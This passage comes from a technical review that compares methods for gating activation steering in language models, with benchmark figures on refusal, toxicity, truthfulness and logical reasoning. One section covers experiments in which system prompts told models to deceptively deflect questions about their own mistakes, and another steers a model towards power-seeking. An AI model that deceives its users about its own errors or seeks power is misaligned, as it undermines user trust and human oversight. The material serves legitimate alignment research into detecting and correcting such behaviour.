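These percentages combine how often the gate fires with how well the refusal vector works. We can roughly separate the two by assuming that the prompts on which the gate fires are typical of their class:

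gated refusal rate = TPR × always-steered rate + (1 − TPR) × unsteered rate

For Hermes 2 Pro, this gives a true positive rate of about 81%. The same calculation on harmless prompts gives a false positive rate of about 1.5%. In six of the seven models, the estimates range from 76% to 83% for true positives and from 0.6% to 7% for false positives. The calculation fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused more harmful prompts with the gate than with constant steering.

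Lee and colleagues measured refusal crudely. They counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "harmful", "violence" and "illegal". An answer that complied but added a warning could therefore count as a refusal.

A further experiment reduces the problem of differing styles. Lee and colleagues had a model rewrite the same Alpaca prompts to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, with a similar sentence structure and length. They then built one condition vector per category. CAST could add refusals for a chosen category, or for either of two categories by firing when either condition held. (Combining conditions this way also combines their mistakes, so the false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the separate rates.)

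Reversing the comparison made a model refuse everything outside one category, including four kinds of request absent from the training data. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other categories.

CAST did much worse as a baseline in a later study. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards truthfulness and three other behaviours, including power-seeking. With CAST, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 41.8% on school mathematics and from 66.3% to 40.5% on a set of science questions. Ungated contrastive activation addition lowered accuracy further, to 14.0% and 25.0%, but it also steered more strongly. On a four-point scale, it raised power-seeking from 1.83 to 2.49, while CAST raised it only to 2.04.

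A hard gate that stays off leaves the answer unchanged, so the gate must have fired on many of the mathematics and science questions. Luo and colleagues also added vectors at every layer, whereas the original method steers only a chosen range, so steering probably did more harm each time the gate fired wrongly. A condition for power-seeking may be harder to define than one for harmful requests. A gate that is selective on harmful prompts may therefore not be selective for other behaviours.

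### Gates that read alignment or familiarity

Angular Steering, which Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025, rotates an activation h within a plane that contains a feature direction d, instead of adding a vector. Its adaptive variant rotates the activation only if d·h is positive. This rule depends on the projection's sign, which CAST discards, but not on its size.

The adaptive rule uses zero as its threshold, which avoids a search, but zero can be a poor threshold for a raw projection. The rule would act on all six activations in the earlier example with three pairs. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Angular Steering kept accuracy on school mathematics at 60.5% and raised power-seeking to 2.13. Those figures don't separate the effect of selecting activations from the effect of rotating them.

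A different approach is to check whether the prompt resembles the data behind the steering directions. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, do this with a method they call COBRAS. A steering direction from questions about common misconceptions may be useful on similar questions, but there is little reason to apply it to an algebra problem. The gate works in four steps:

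1. Rescale all activations to length 1 and compute a transport plan, which specifies how to move the undesired examples onto the desired ones with little deviation from random motion. This gives every example a weight. The calculation is iterative, but it fits no classifier.
2. Take the activation x at the prompt's last token. Add up its closeness to the undesired examples using their weights, do the same for the desired examples, and multiply the two sums. The result measures how much support the data gives for steering this prompt.
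3. Find the share r of held-out prompts from the original task that have more support than x.
4. Set the gate to

g = min[1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)]

where p is a setting between 0 and 1. If p is 0.9, the gate is fully open for any prompt with r up to 0.9. It is half open at r = 0.95, and it closes completely if the prompt has less support than every reference prompt. About 10% of prompts from the original task will therefore receive weaker steering. Setting this rule requires typical prompts from the task, but no labels showing which of them need steering.

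COBRAS computes g once per prompt and multiplies it by a second factor that changes from token to token:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κ·cos(x, μ)))

Here μ is the mean difference and κ controls how sharply s changes with the cosine. With κ = 5, tokens with cosines of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 have factors of 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12, so tokens already aligned with the desired behaviour get a smaller push. DSAS uses the same sigmoid curve with a trained probe, but here the midpoint is always at a cosine of zero, even if zero doesn't separate the classes.

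On Llama 3.1 8B, COBRAS raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 43.0% to 68.1%. Accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge stayed close to the unsteered model's, but steering reduced that accuracy more when the gate was removed.

Dalili and colleagues also tested a simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples, with four steering methods, including COBRAS. With all four, the model stayed nearly as accurate on mathematics and general knowledge as it was without steering, but the gate lowered the truthfulness score by 1.8 to 4.5 points. A familiarity gate can therefore protect unrelated tasks regardless of how the method steers. However, it doesn't detect whether a familiar question needs steering. If the model would already answer such a question truthfully, only s can reduce the push.

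### Steering the tokens below a probe's boundary

A logistic probe provides a direction and a boundary, and the distance from that boundary can determine how strongly to steer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested two gates of this kind on models whose system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message, told them to be dishonest or dismissive.

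To train a probe for honesty, Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each one twice, once instructed to report truthfully and once instructed to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a logistic probe to separate honest answers from dishonest ones.

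Let u be the probe's weight vector w scaled to length 1. Each token then has a score ρ = u·h, and the boundary lies at m = −b/‖w‖, where the probe's probability is 0.5. Both gates leave a token unchanged if its score is at or above m. They differ in what they do to the rest:

- **Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP)** moves every token below the boundary to the same target score: h′ = h + (t − ρ)u. The target is t = μ₊ + ασ₊, where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers' scores.
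- **Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP)** pushes in proportion to the distance from the boundary: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u. With α = 1, the token lands as far above the boundary as it started below.

Suppose dishonest answers average 0 and honest ones 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the honest ones and a boundary at 2. The table shows where three tokens end up if uniform steering adds 4 to every score, StTP has α = 2 (a target of 5), and StMP has α = 1:

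| Original score | Uniform steering | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 5.8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

StTP's push stops abruptly at the boundary. It moves a token at 1.99 by about 3 but doesn't move one at 2.01, and the token that started at 1.8 ends up above the one that started at 3. StMP's push shrinks to zero at the boundary, so a small error in locating the boundary has little effect. StMP doesn't fit the gated equation exactly, because its push has no upper limit and g can't exceed 1.

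Herbster and colleagues chose much larger strengths for honesty than those in the example. StTP used α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. Single tokens vary more than σ₊ suggests, because averaging over an answer smooths out variation. StMP used α = 4, so a token that starts x below the boundary lands 7x above it. Uniform steering added four times the gap between the class averages.

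### What the boundary gained over uniform steering

Herbster and colleagues compared the two gates with uniform steering along the same vector. On 112 new scenarios, another language model rated each answer for honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MASK, a separate test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These are the results for honesty steering in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

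| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU (%) | MASK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2 | 53.6 |
| Uniform steering | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 77.1 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 81.2 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 75.5 |

With an honest system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence, so all three methods recovered much of the lost honesty. But the gates didn't consistently improve honesty over uniform steering. StTP did slightly better, and StMP did worse. In Qwen3.6-27B, uniform steering raised honesty from 31 to 80, while StTP raised it to 66 and StMP to 54. Herbster and colleagues chose each method's layer and strength using results from this kind of test, so the honesty scores may be somewhat optimistic.

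StMP's clearest benefit was preserving other abilities. It lost about 3 points on MMLU, while uniform steering, which steers every token, lost about 13 and StTP lost about 16. The probe learned to separate honest from dishonest accounts of a mistake, but in Llama the activations of ordinary questions also fell near or below its boundary. StTP lost the most because it pushed many of these neutral tokens all the way to its distant target, while StMP pushed tokens near the boundary much less.

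A boundary between two classes doesn't show where text unrelated to either class will fall. When Herbster and colleagues steered for compassion instead, the problem mostly disappeared. MMLU was 82.1% with StMP and 78.3% with StTP, against about 75% under uniform steering. StTP also preserved other abilities when steering Qwen towards honesty. Testing the gate on neutral text would show in advance whether the boundary is suitable.

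Both gates also reduced repetition in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn conversations about concealed failures and 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. They counted how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and how many four-word sequences had appeared before. The model repeated itself most under uniform steering, less under StTP and least under StMP. In the conversations about failures, it repeated itself about as much under StMP as with an honest prompt.

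With uniform steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within individual replies to the distressed user also rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while it stayed stable with StMP. Coherence declined over the conversation with uniform steering but not with either gate. These results fit the idea that unnecessary displacements add up over a long text, although the methods also differ in how strongly they steer the tokens they select.

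Most of the effect on honesty came from steering tokens in the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer tokens, honesty in Llama reached 38 with uniform steering and 42 with each gate, compared with 62 to 77 when they steered the prompt too. Steering the prompt probably weakens the instruction to deceive before the model starts to answer, which a gate that acts only during generation could not do.

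The gates add almost no computing time. Each token took 60.9 milliseconds on average without steering, 60.8 with StTP and 61.3 with StMP. Herbster and colleagues attribute these differences to measurement noise.

### How much the trained direction matters

The probe's direction was almost the same as the mean difference in three of the four combinations of model and behaviour. Averaged over layers, the cosine between them was 0.99 for compassion in Llama, 0.98 for compassion in Qwen and 0.94 for honesty in Llama. It was 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

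These values are far above the 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker found between their best detectors and the mean difference. One likely reason is that 50 examples per class are too few to estimate well how thousands of numbers vary together, so the probe depends mostly on the class averages.

When the probe's direction and the mean difference nearly coincide, replacing the first with the second should change little. The useful part of training may then be the fitted boundary, which supplies a threshold without a separate search. But one can also set a boundary along the mean difference, for instance halfway between the average scores of the two classes. Herbster and colleagues did not test that alternative, so their results don't show that a useful boundary has to come from a probe.

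### MERA and the smallest sufficient push

Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses distance from a boundary. Its linear probe predicts the model's error, so a high score means the model is likely to be wrong. MERA then solves for the smallest change to the activation that lowers the predicted error to an acceptable level τ.

If the score is s = w·h + b and exceeds τ, we need a change δ with w·δ = τ − s. Any part of δ that is perpendicular to w makes the change longer without affecting the score, so the shortest solution lies along w:

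δ = −[(s − τ)/‖w‖²] w

If the score is at or below τ, δ is zero. Suppose w is (3, 4), b is 0, τ is 5, and the activation is (2, 1). The score is 10, so δ is −(5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation, (1.4, 0.2), has a score of 5.

The formula determines both which activations to steer and how strongly. An activation twice as far past the boundary is pushed twice as far. StMP with α = ½ would make the same change if it used the same probe and boundary. Herbster and colleagues used α = 4 for honesty, which pushes activations eight times as far.

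Steering is constructed to bring the predicted error to τ, but the model's actual error may not fall, because a good detector can be a weak steering vector. Hedström and colleagues therefore calibrate τ by how much steering improves performance on labelled examples, and do not steer if they find no reliable improvement. CAST's grid search optimizes only how well the gate classifies prompts.

### The gates compared

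The table summarises the six gates. "Labels" covers whatever labelled data goes into the signal or the threshold.

| Gate | Signal | Labels | Threshold rule | Decides for each | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Absolute cosine with a principal component, modified by tanh | Prompts that meet or don't meet the condition | Highest F1 in a grid search | Prompt | Hard |
| Adaptive Angular Steering | Sign of the projection onto a feature direction | Contrasting examples | Zero | Token | Hard |
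| COBRAS | Similarity to the contrasting examples, and cosine with the mean difference | Desired and undesired examples | Percentile among familiar prompts; the token factor is centred on zero | Prompt, with a further factor for each token | Soft |
| StTP | Projection onto a logistic probe's direction | Answers with and without the behaviour | The probe's boundary | Token | Hard selection, then a push to a fixed target |
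| StMP | Projection onto a logistic probe's direction | Answers with and without the behaviour | The probe's boundary | Token | Hard selection, then a push that grows with distance |
| MERA | Error predicted by a linear probe | Examples with known errors | Calibrated on the improvement from steering | Activation | Hard selection, then the smallest push that reaches the threshold |

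## Which kind of gate did better when both were tested?

In the main comparison, DSAS reduced toxicity more than CAST on all three models. DSAS gates with a trained probe and CAST with a fixed direction, but the two methods differ in much more than that. When a later study gave them the same steering vector and layer, each did better in two of four tests.

### How DSAS builds its gate

The gate has to distinguish a source set of sentences, which show the behaviour to remove, from a control set, which steering should leave alone. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues took 32 sentences for each set from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of text rated for toxicity. They used another 32 non-toxic sentences to help build the steering function, but not the gate.

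1. Run the model on the 64 source and control sentences. At each layer, average the activations over each sentence's tokens.
2. Subtract the overall mean m from these averages and find their first five principal components.
3. Describe each average by its five coordinates along those components, and fit a logistic probe that separates source from control.
4. Convert the probe's five weights q into one direction, w = Uq, where the columns of U are the five components.
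5. During generation, calculate s = w·(h − m) + b for every token at every layer, and multiply the steering strength by g = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The probe has only six fitted numbers per layer (five weights and an offset), so it has little room to overfit 64 examples. However, w can only combine directions along which the sentences vary a lot, so it misses directions with less variation that might separate the classes better. This seems to have had little effect on accuracy here, which was similar with five components, with more, and without this reduction. A single component was too few. Using five components also made training 40 to 57 times faster.

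The probe is trained on whole sentences because individual tokens had no labels, but it is then applied to individual tokens, which vary more than sentence averages do. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared tokens that the probe scored above 0.75 with tokens it scored below 0.25. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap between the two groups was 2.84 times the gap between the average source and target sentences. The researchers use this ratio to justify higher steering strengths with DSAS than without it. The ratio is probably inflated, since selecting tokens by the probe's own scores widens the gap.

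Steering at one layer also affects the gates at later layers. Each probe is trained on unsteered activations, but during generation it is applied to activations that have been steered at earlier layers. If that steering moved a token's activations away from toxicity, later probes should give the token a lower probability of being toxic, and it should be steered less. Checking every token at every layer slowed generation by about 2% to 6% compared with ungated steering.

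### Toxicity at a common limit on capability loss

A gate can look better just because its user chose a more favourable steering strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore varied the strength of each method and reported the lowest toxicity it reached while perplexity on Wikipedia (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3% of its original value.

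The test prompts came from a different dataset, designed to provoke toxic answers, and a classifier rated the model's completions. The table gives the toxicity of those completions in per cent:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
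| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| Inference-time intervention (ITI) | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |

LinEAS learns a simple map at each layer that makes the activations of undesired examples resemble those of desired ones. Adding the DSAS gate lowered toxicity in all nine combinations of model and steering method. This is good evidence that the gate helps, because each comparison used the same steering method with and without it.

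The comparison with CAST is harder to interpret. CAST did better than ungated CAA on both Qwen models but much worse on Gemma. On Gemma, MMLU was 53.07% with CAST and 53.08% without steering, and perplexity barely changed, so CAST used almost none of the permitted capability loss. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues explain that CAST's gate rarely turned on, and that a higher steering strength can't help on prompts where the gate stays off.

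On Qwen 2.5 7B, DSAS led CAST by only 1.3 percentage points on toxicity, and CAST kept a higher MMLU score (74.3% against 73.0%). Someone who cared more about general knowledge than about that small difference in toxicity could reasonably prefer CAST for that model.

MERA also uses a trained probe, but it left more toxicity than CAST on both Qwen models and far less on Gemma. So even within this table, a trained probe didn't always do better than a fixed direction. MERA uses its probe's direction for steering as well as gating, so its results don't isolate the quality of its gate either.

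AlphaSteer (Sheng et al., 2025) has no separate gate. It learns a matrix that computes a steering vector from each activation. A constraint keeps this vector close to zero for benign activations, and a least-squares fit makes it resemble a refusal vector for harmful ones. For Gemma 2 2B, this matrix has 2,304 × 2,304 entries, or about 5.3 million per layer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues think AlphaSteer overfits when data is scarce, which would explain why it did worse than ungated CAA on Gemma and on the larger Qwen model. They tested on small datasets, which suit DSAS, so AlphaSteer might do better with more examples.

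They also trained the gate and the LinEAS map together. They had to penalize changes to the control sentences, because otherwise the gate opened almost fully for everything. With the penalty, toxicity was 5.18%, 1.64% and 12.89% on the three models. Joint training helped on Gemma, hurt on the smaller Qwen model and made almost no difference on the larger one.

### How good the DSAS gate is as a detector

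On 600 held-out comments, half of them toxic, the gate's accuracy was 76% to 80% and its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88. It was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.025 to 0.049. Temperature scaling changed that error by little more than 0.01.

These figures describe sentence averages, but the gate acts on tokens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the gate more directly on 2,000 posts in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic posts, it ranked toxic tokens above other tokens with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76. Under the equal-spread normal model, a hard gate with that AUROC would catch only about 18% to 26% of toxic tokens while wrongly steering 5% of the others.

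DSAS reduced toxicity substantially anyway. One likely reason is that toxic words depend on the text around them, so steering neighbouring tokens can help too. A soft gate also applies some steering to tokens that a strict hard gate would miss.

The probe was trained on 4 to 512 sentences, with 100 random samples of each size, to see how much data it needs. With more sentences, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it varied less from sample to sample. A user with only a few examples therefore risks lower accuracy on average, and also a sample that happens to produce an unusually poor probe.

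### Does a random classifier fall back to ordinary steering?

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues claim that DSAS reverts to ordinary steering even with a random classifier. This is true if the probe gives every token a probability of 0.5, because then

h′ = h + 0.5αv

which is ordinary steering at half strength. Doubling α restores the full push.

A test of the claim on Qwen 2.5 1.5B added noise to the activations used to train the probe. As the noise grew, the trade-off between toxicity and capability approached that of ungated CAA at roughly half strength.

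But large noise almost guarantees outputs near 0.5 because it shrinks the probe's weights, which has little to do with random classification. With n balanced examples and uninformative labels, logistic regression typically gives an input a weight of about 2/(σ√n), where σ is the input's standard deviation. With 64 examples and noise that raises σ to 100, the weight is about 0.0025. The trained probe is then applied to activations without added noise, so their scores stay close to zero. An activation 2 units from the mean gets a score of about 0.005 and a g of 0.501.

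Shuffling the labels would be a harder test, because the training inputs would keep their normal spread. With each of the five components measured in units of its own standard deviation, a typical weight would then be about 0.25. The scores would have a standard deviation of 0.25 × √5, or 0.56, so g would lie between 0.36 and 0.64 for about two thirds of sentence averages, which is still fairly close to half strength. But if individual tokens vary three times as much as averages, the corresponding range is 0.16 to 0.84, and the gate would arbitrarily steer some tokens about five times as hard as others. These differences might partly cancel across layers.

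A confidently wrong probe is more dangerous than a random one. On text unlike the probe's training data, g could be near 1 on harmless tokens or near 0 on toxic ones, and neither is equivalent to ordinary steering. The noise test doesn't cover such errors.

The fallback also depends on the version of DSAS. In the banana experiment, DSAS skipped every layer where the probe's accuracy was below 75%. Another version multiplies g by 2A − 1, where A is the probe's cross-validated accuracy, or by 0 if 2A − 1 is negative. Both versions turn steering off completely when the probe's accuracy is 50%. This suits users who worry about unneeded steering, while those who worry about missing toxic text may prefer steering at half strength.

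### What else differs between DSAS and CAST

The toxicity table compares two complete methods, which differ in at least seven ways besides training:

| Choice | DSAS | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Soft | Hard |
| Timing | Decides at every token | Decides once, while the model processes the prompt |
| Layers the gate reads | Every steered layer has its own gate | One to three early layers produce one decision |
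| Layers steered | All | 15 to 23 |
| Score | Has a sign and a fitted offset | Absolute cosine with a searched threshold |
| Steering vector | Comes from the method that DSAS gates | Its own behaviour vector |
| Tuning | Done by its developers | Done by the developers of DSAS |

Some of these differences are part of CAST's normal design. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on editing a model's weights to make it refuse selectively, ran CAST's official code as a baseline, and CAST again checked its condition only on the prompt and in early layers.

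The tuning may have put CAST at a disadvantage. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues searched only thresholds from 0 to 0.05, although CAST's developers had used higher values for some models. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the best threshold found in this search was 0.049, close to the upper limit, so a wider search might have found a better one.

The resulting gates were also weak detectors, with F1 scores of 70% to 73%. A gate that fires on everything gets 67% if half of the examples are positive. To get an F1 of 72.8%, the Gemma gate must have fired on at least 57% of the positive examples in the search. If it seldom fired on the test prompts, its threshold must have transferred poorly to them. A different threshold might have fixed this without changing the direction.

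### A closer comparison on a single layer

Fereidouni and colleagues removed several of these differences in their paper on GAPS. They used CAST and DSAS as baselines for their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour one over the other. Both gates controlled the same mean-difference vector at layer 15, acted on the newest token during generation, and used the same contrasting examples. The limits on perplexity and MMLU were again 5% and 3%, although the researchers measured MMLU by the probability of the correct option.

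They tested toxicity with 500 prompts and ten continuations of each. They also tried to remove seven concepts, such as babies and football, from 1,000 continuations per concept, with another language model judging whether the concept was present. Lower is better throughout:

| Test | Model | CAST | DSAS | CAST with GAPS | DSAS with GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations (%) | Gemma 3 4B | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.14 | 0.48 |
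| Toxic continuations (%) | Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.56 | 4.06 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Concept present (% of unsteered rate) | Gemma 3 4B | 64.66 | 67.96 | 49.45 | 53.05 |
| Concept present (% of unsteered rate) | Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.78 | 66.38 | 61.35 | 59.24 |

Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma's continuations and 6.42% of Qwen's were toxic. The gaps between CAST and DSAS are small by comparison. On Gemma, CAST produced 185 toxic continuations out of 5,000 and DSAS produced 176. Even if all the continuations were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points, twice the difference.

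DSAS's toxicity probe had 5,000 examples per class here instead of 32, but its earlier advantage disappeared when the methods shared a vector and a layer. If that advantage had come mainly from the fitted direction, more data should have made it clearer. This suggests that much of it came from gating many layers separately, from CAST's tuning, or from both. The evidence is only indirect because the models and test prompts also changed.

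The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the signal. DSAS uses a soft gate and CAST a hard one, their scores have different forms, and Fereidouni and colleagues don't report how they chose CAST's threshold.

### Gates for individual numbers in the activation

GAPS adds a second kind of selection. CAST and DSAS decide how much of the steering vector to add, while GAPS also decides which of the activation's numbers to change:

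h′ = h + αg(h)(m ⊙ v)

Here m is a list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An entry of m is 1 only if the matching number passes two tests.

The separability test runs once, before anyone uses the model. For each number in the activation, it calculates the AUROC with which that number alone separates the two classes. The number passes if its AUROC is more than 7σ₀ away from 0.5, where

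σ₀ = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)]

is the standard deviation expected by chance for classes of n₁ and n₂ examples. With 700 examples of each, the AUROC has to be below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000 of each, anything outside roughly 0.46 to 0.54 passes.

The posterior test runs at every token. It fits a normal distribution to each number in each class and steers a number only if its current value is more likely under the undesired class. For example, if a number averages 3 in toxic text and 1 in other text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, it is steered only when its value is above 2, so a value that has already fallen to 1.5 is left unchanged.

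If the classes have different spreads, the rule can also pass very low values, because they are more likely under the wider distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 in toxic text and 1 in other text, it passes values above about 2.2 and below about −1.6. The steering vector lowers the value by 2α, so it would push a value of −2 even further from both averages. Such low values should be rare, but requiring the value to be on the toxic side of the desired average would prevent the problem.

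Adding the two tests reduced the score in all eight combinations, each time by more than the gap between CAST and DSAS. The posterior test contributed more than the separability test, and did better on its own in seven of the eight combinations.

Fereidouni and colleagues chose the cut-off of 7 by trying five values on Gemma with DSAS, the setting that produced their best result. Toxicity ranged from 0.40% to 0.70% across those values, so the choice of cut-off can't explain most of the drop from 3.52% to 0.48%. In these experiments, finer selection with untrained statistics mattered more than the choice between CAST and DSAS.

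### Nearest neighbours instead of a condition vector

A condition vector compresses all the labelled examples into one direction. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether keeping the individual examples works better. The models had to judge whether an argument was logically valid, regardless of whether its conclusion was plausible. For instance, "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" counts as valid despite its absurd content.

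The steering vector is the average activation on correct judgements minus the average on wrong ones. Steering with a fixed positive α improved accuracy on invalid arguments, and a negative α improved it on valid ones. The gate therefore sets the sign of α instead of turning steering on or off.

In their adaptation of CAST, the gate compares an activation with two condition vectors, the average activation for valid arguments and the average for invalid ones. Let u₊ and u₋ be these averages scaled to length 1. If both cosines are positive, the activation is closer to the valid average when

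h·(u₊ − u₋) > 0

This is a linear score along a fixed direction, with a threshold of zero. Zero is a sensible threshold because it is halfway between the scores of u₊ and u₋.

Their new method, K-CAST, stores the labelled activations, finds the k nearest to the new one by cosine similarity, and takes a majority vote. It fits no classifier either, but its boundary can curve. Valentino and colleagues tested both gates on the two models that hadn't responded to a fixed α without worked examples in the prompt. The content effect in the table measures how far accuracy depends on an argument's plausibility and on whether it is valid, so lower is better:

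| Model | Measure | No steering | CAST | K-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy (%) | 77.79 | 81.04 | 92.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Content effect | 17.50 | 15.74 | 4.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Accuracy (%) | 85.29 | 85.86 | 85.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Content effect | 7.12 | 4.42 | 5.19 |

K-CAST clearly did better on Llama, and the two gates were about equal on Qwen. Both methods use the same kind of contrastive steering vector in the same part of the model, at the last token of the prompt. Their equations differ only in how they choose the sign. But the results table doesn't list the steering strength used for each result, so the strength may have differed between the methods.

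The gate is also unusually powerful on this task because it classifies arguments as valid or invalid, which is the question the model has to answer. The push then moves the model towards one answer or the other, so much of the gain on Llama may come from the nearest-neighbour classifier solving the task and overriding the model. A toxicity gate can't do this, because detecting toxic text doesn't supply a better continuation.

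This experiment compares two untrained signals, so it can't show whether a trained probe would do better than either. Valentino and colleagues had already trained linear probes for validity to help choose a layer, so adding a probe gate would have taken little extra work.

### Studies that hold the steering fixed

Two other studies come close to isolating the choice of gate. Eshraghi and colleagues fixed the vector, the strength and the share of tokens that each method could steer, so their methods differed only in which tokens they picked. They tested the simple gate that steers the least aligned tokens and a gate with a memory, which becomes more likely to steer when recent tokens have also fallen short of the target. Both gates changed behaviour more than picking tokens at random or by the uncertainty of the next-token prediction. The gate with a memory had its clearest advantage when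 only a small share of tokens could be steered. Both gates used the same fixed direction, so these results don't show how a trained probe would compare.

Dalili and colleagues tried both of their untrained gates with COBRAS steering on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering without a gate cut accuracy on school mathematics from 48.7% to 1.3%. The nearest-neighbour gate kept it at 47.7% and COBRAS's own gate at 48.6%, and the two gates had similar truthfulness scores (63.6% and 64.8%). In this test, having a gate mattered much more than which gate was used. That may often be true when the unrelated task is as easy to distinguish from the steering target as mathematics is from questions about common misconceptions.

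None of these comparisons swaps a trained probe for a fixed direction while keeping the rest of the gate the same.

### An experiment that changes only the signal

The missing experiment needs a condition for which the two signals really differ, unlike compassion in Llama, where Herbster and colleagues found them almost identical. The steering vector also has to work when it is always on. With those conditions met, the experiment could run as follows:

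1. Divide the labelled prompts into four separate parts, for building directions, setting thresholds, choosing the steering strength and testing.
2. Compute one mean-difference steering vector from the first part. Choose its layer and strength by steering every prompt in the third part, and then leave them unchanged.
3. Compute all the gating signals from the first part as well, using activations from one layer and one token, such as the last token of the prompt. The signals are a mean difference, a logistic probe with a tuned ridge penalty, and 100 random directions. The gate should read a layer before the steered one, so that steering can't change the score.
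4. Give every signal a hard gate. Set each threshold on the same negative examples from the second part so that the false positive rate is 5%, and repeat at 1%. Check the actual rates on the test prompts.
5. Generate two answers to each test prompt, one with steering and one without, and score both for the target behaviour and for general quality.

The last step keeps the experiment cheap. A hard gate that decides once per prompt always produces one of those two answers, so researchers can evaluate any number of gates without generating more text. If yᵢ is the score of the steered answer to prompt i, xᵢ that of the unsteered answer, and gᵢ the gate's decision, the total for gate A minus the total for gate B is

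Σᵢ (gᵢᴬ − gᵢᴮ)(yᵢ − xᵢ)

The gates' results can differ only on prompts where the gates disagree. A probe that catches more positives therefore helps only if steering improves the answers to those extra prompts, which may be harder to steer than the ones both gates catch.

The number of test prompts needed to compare two gates depends on how different the gates are. Suppose the probe catches 72% of positive prompts, the mean-difference gate catches 50%, they disagree on 30%, and steering fixes 60% of the prompts on which a gate fires. A paired test then needs about 80 positive prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the gates instead catch 75% and 72% and disagree on 15%, the test needs about 2,200. Studies with a few hundred prompts can therefore miss differences as small as those between many published detectors.

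A random direction should fire on about 5% of positives when its false positive rate is 5%. But real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so one random direction can line up with the condition by luck. Testing 100 random directions shows how much of a gate's benefit luck could explain. A second control should shuffle each gate's decisions among the test prompts. This keeps the number of firings the same and shows how much of the benefit comes from firing on the right prompts.

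It would also help to decide in advance what counts as success. Sadeghi and Becker required their gate to keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and cause at most half of the unwanted abstentions on questions the model had answered correctly. The same rule could apply to every signal here.

Gates that decide at every token whether to steer need a separate experiment. Steering one token changes the text that follows, so the researchers can't reuse the two answers and have to generate new text with each gate. The random control should steer the same share of tokens in runs of similar length, as in *VERS*.

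A fair comparison of soft gates requires calibrating each signal s separately, using g = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + c))) with a and c fitted to the same labelled examples. A fixed direction then has two fitted numbers as well, but the direction itself stays untrained. There are eight gates to test, since each can use either signal, act hard or soft, and decide per prompt or per token. Testing all eight with the same steering vector would show how much of DSAS's lead over CAST came from the trained direction and how much from the way the gate acts.

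## Why can a gate with an accurate probe still fail to help?

A gate helps only if it fires where steering improves the answer, and a probe that detects a condition well may not pick out those places. Let eᵢ be the change in score that steering would bring on prompt i, and gᵢ the gate's decision. For a gate that decides once per prompt, the average gain is

mean(g·e) = mean(g) × mean(e) + cov(g, e)

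The first term is the gain the gate would produce by firing at random equally often, and the covariance is the additional gain from firing on the right prompts.

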